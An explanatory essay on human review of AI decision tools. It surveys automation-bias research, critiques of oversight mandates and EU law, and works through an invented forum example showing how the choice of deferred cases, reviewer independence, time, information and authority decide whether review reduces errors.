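In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

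A radiologist's reading of a scan can be medically right or wrong, whereas moderators often judge whether something breaks a norm. Moderators might trust their own view of rudeness more than a radiologist trusts a first impression of a scan, or they might defer to the tool more because they have no firm standard to check its answer against.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied something closer to normative decisions in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow the advice when it discriminated as when it was fair, although companies often include a person in such decisions to prevent discrimination.

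Other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They could hear what the caller was describing and look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score alone. This evidence is more relevant than most experiments because it comes from real decisions by trained people, although it covers just one office.

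Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms more than human experts, but it doesn't show that people check advice well, because they may defer too much to both.

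The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So adding a less accurate reviewer to an accurate tool can produce more mistakes if the reviewer overrules the tool when it is right.

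### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt bad tools.

Critics consider an agency's proposed tool unreliable, so the agency promises that an official will make every final decision. The promise satisfies legislators, and the agency buys the tool. The official has hundreds of cases and mostly follows the tool. When its mistakes come to light, the agency and the company that built it can both say the official was responsible.

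In experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even minimal human review made people rate a robot court as fair as a human one, which supports one step in this argument. Robodebt shows another limit of oversight. An official who checked each debt against the department's formula would have approved the unlawful ones, because the error was in the formula itself.

Green proposes that before an agency uses a tool, it must show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

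But laws can require more of oversight than a person's presence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. These duties should help, though a warning about automation bias may not do much to reduce it. The EU's AI omnibus law has postponed the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

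The Uber case suggests that a rule requiring human involvement can help people challenge a system even if the reviewers are mediocre. Under Article 22, the regulator had to establish only that nobody had reviewed the suspensions. Otherwise, each driver might have had to prove that a suspension was mistaken, using trip data and fraud scores that Uber held.

Green's objection seems right when an agency justifies adopting a doubtful tool by promising human review. It is much weaker against a right to have a person reconsider a decision after it has gone against someone, because the person affected can then supply new facts and the reviewer has a reason to look for a mistake.

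### Sending the uncertain cases to people

If reviewers can't check everything, an organisation needs a way to choose which cases they see. Deferral usually works like this:

1. The tool gives each post a score.
2. It decides the posts with very high or very low scores by itself.
3. It sends posts with scores close to the threshold to a person, along with any case where a mistake would be serious.
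4. The person's decision replaces the tool's.

On the invented forum with 10,000 posts, the tool made 284 errors, counting both wrong flags and missed violations. Suppose the forum sends the 500 posts with the most uncertain scores to people, and these contain 170 of the errors. The tool decides the other 9,500 posts alone and gets 114 of them wrong.

Reviewers who judge the 500 posts independently and are wrong 10% of the time will make 50 errors. Reviewers who accept 80% of the tool's errors, and add none of their own, will leave 136.

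| | Errors in the 9,500 posts | Errors in the 500 posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 114 | 170 | 284 |
| Independent reviewers | 114 | 50 | 164 |
| Reviewers who mostly follow the tool | 114 | 136 | 250 |

The forum pays for 500 reviews in each case. Independent reviewers remove 120 errors and the others remove 34, even though the independent reviewers also wrongly reverse 33 of the tool's correct decisions.

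The choice of posts to review matters as much as the reviewers. If the forum picked 500 posts at random, they would contain only about 14 of the tool's errors. Independent reviewers would replace those 14 with 50 errors of their own, bringing the total to about 320, which is more than with no review.

For the same reason, more review isn't always better. Suppose the tool is wrong about 40 of the next 500 most uncertain posts, or 8%. Reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would make 50 errors on these posts, and the total would rise from 164 to 174. If the aim is only to reduce errors, the forum shouldn't send people posts that the tool judges more accurately than they do.

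A tool's uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where people can help, because a moderator may lack the same facts. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model to defer to a person where the person is likely to do better. This requires records of how the reviewers have decided similar cases, and the model has to be retrained when the reviewers change.

The tool will have been confident when it made some of the 114 remaining errors, as it might be when judging the truck that residents wanted as a war memorial. The forum can find these errors only through complaints or by checking a random sample of confident decisions.

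Deferring cases to people based on uncertainty can also conflict with the law. Engineers tend to defer cases when the tool's confidence is low, but Article 22 depends on how the decision affects someone. If a platform's software blocks a driver's account for fraud without human involvement, the decision is solely automated, even at 99.9% confidence. To comply, the platform has to send such a case to a person because of its consequences, even when it expects that person to reach the same decision.

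### What makes a review meaningful?

The reviewer needs enough time. In 10 seconds, a moderator can check a post for a slur but can't read the thread to find out who is joking. Reviewing the forum's 500 posts takes one moderator under an hour and a half at 10 seconds each, but 25 hours at three minutes each.

The reviewer also needs information that the tool didn't use. The hotline staff could hear the caller, which may be why they recognised some of the bad scores. A moderator who sees only the post and a score of 0.82 is likely to follow the score when unsure. For an account ban, useful information would include the user's explanation and any sign that someone had hacked the account.

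Reviewers must also be free to overrule the tool. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 calls for assessors who have real authority to overrule an algorithm and use that authority when the case warrants it. An employer can take that authority away without changing any written policy. If moderators have to write a paragraph to overrule the tool but can agree in one click, or if every disagreement lowers their performance rating, most will learn to agree.

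It may also help to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked them less, though, so a company that chooses software by asking moderators what they prefer may choose the wrong design.

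Finally, the organisation has to measure how often reviewers overrule the tool, and whether they are right to. On the forum, the independent reviewers would overrule it on 186 of the 500 posts (37%), and the reviewers who mostly follow the tool would overrule it on 34 (7%). A rate of 7% does not prove that the review is poor, because good reviewers would also rarely overrule an excellent tool.

To tell the difference, the forum could take 40 posts that its specialists have already decided, attach the wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the queue. The independent reviewers should catch about 36 of them and the others about 8. The forum must correct any wrong decisions on these posts before they reach users. It should also repeat the test, since moderators who were careful in their first month may be less careful after a year of seeing the tool get most things right.
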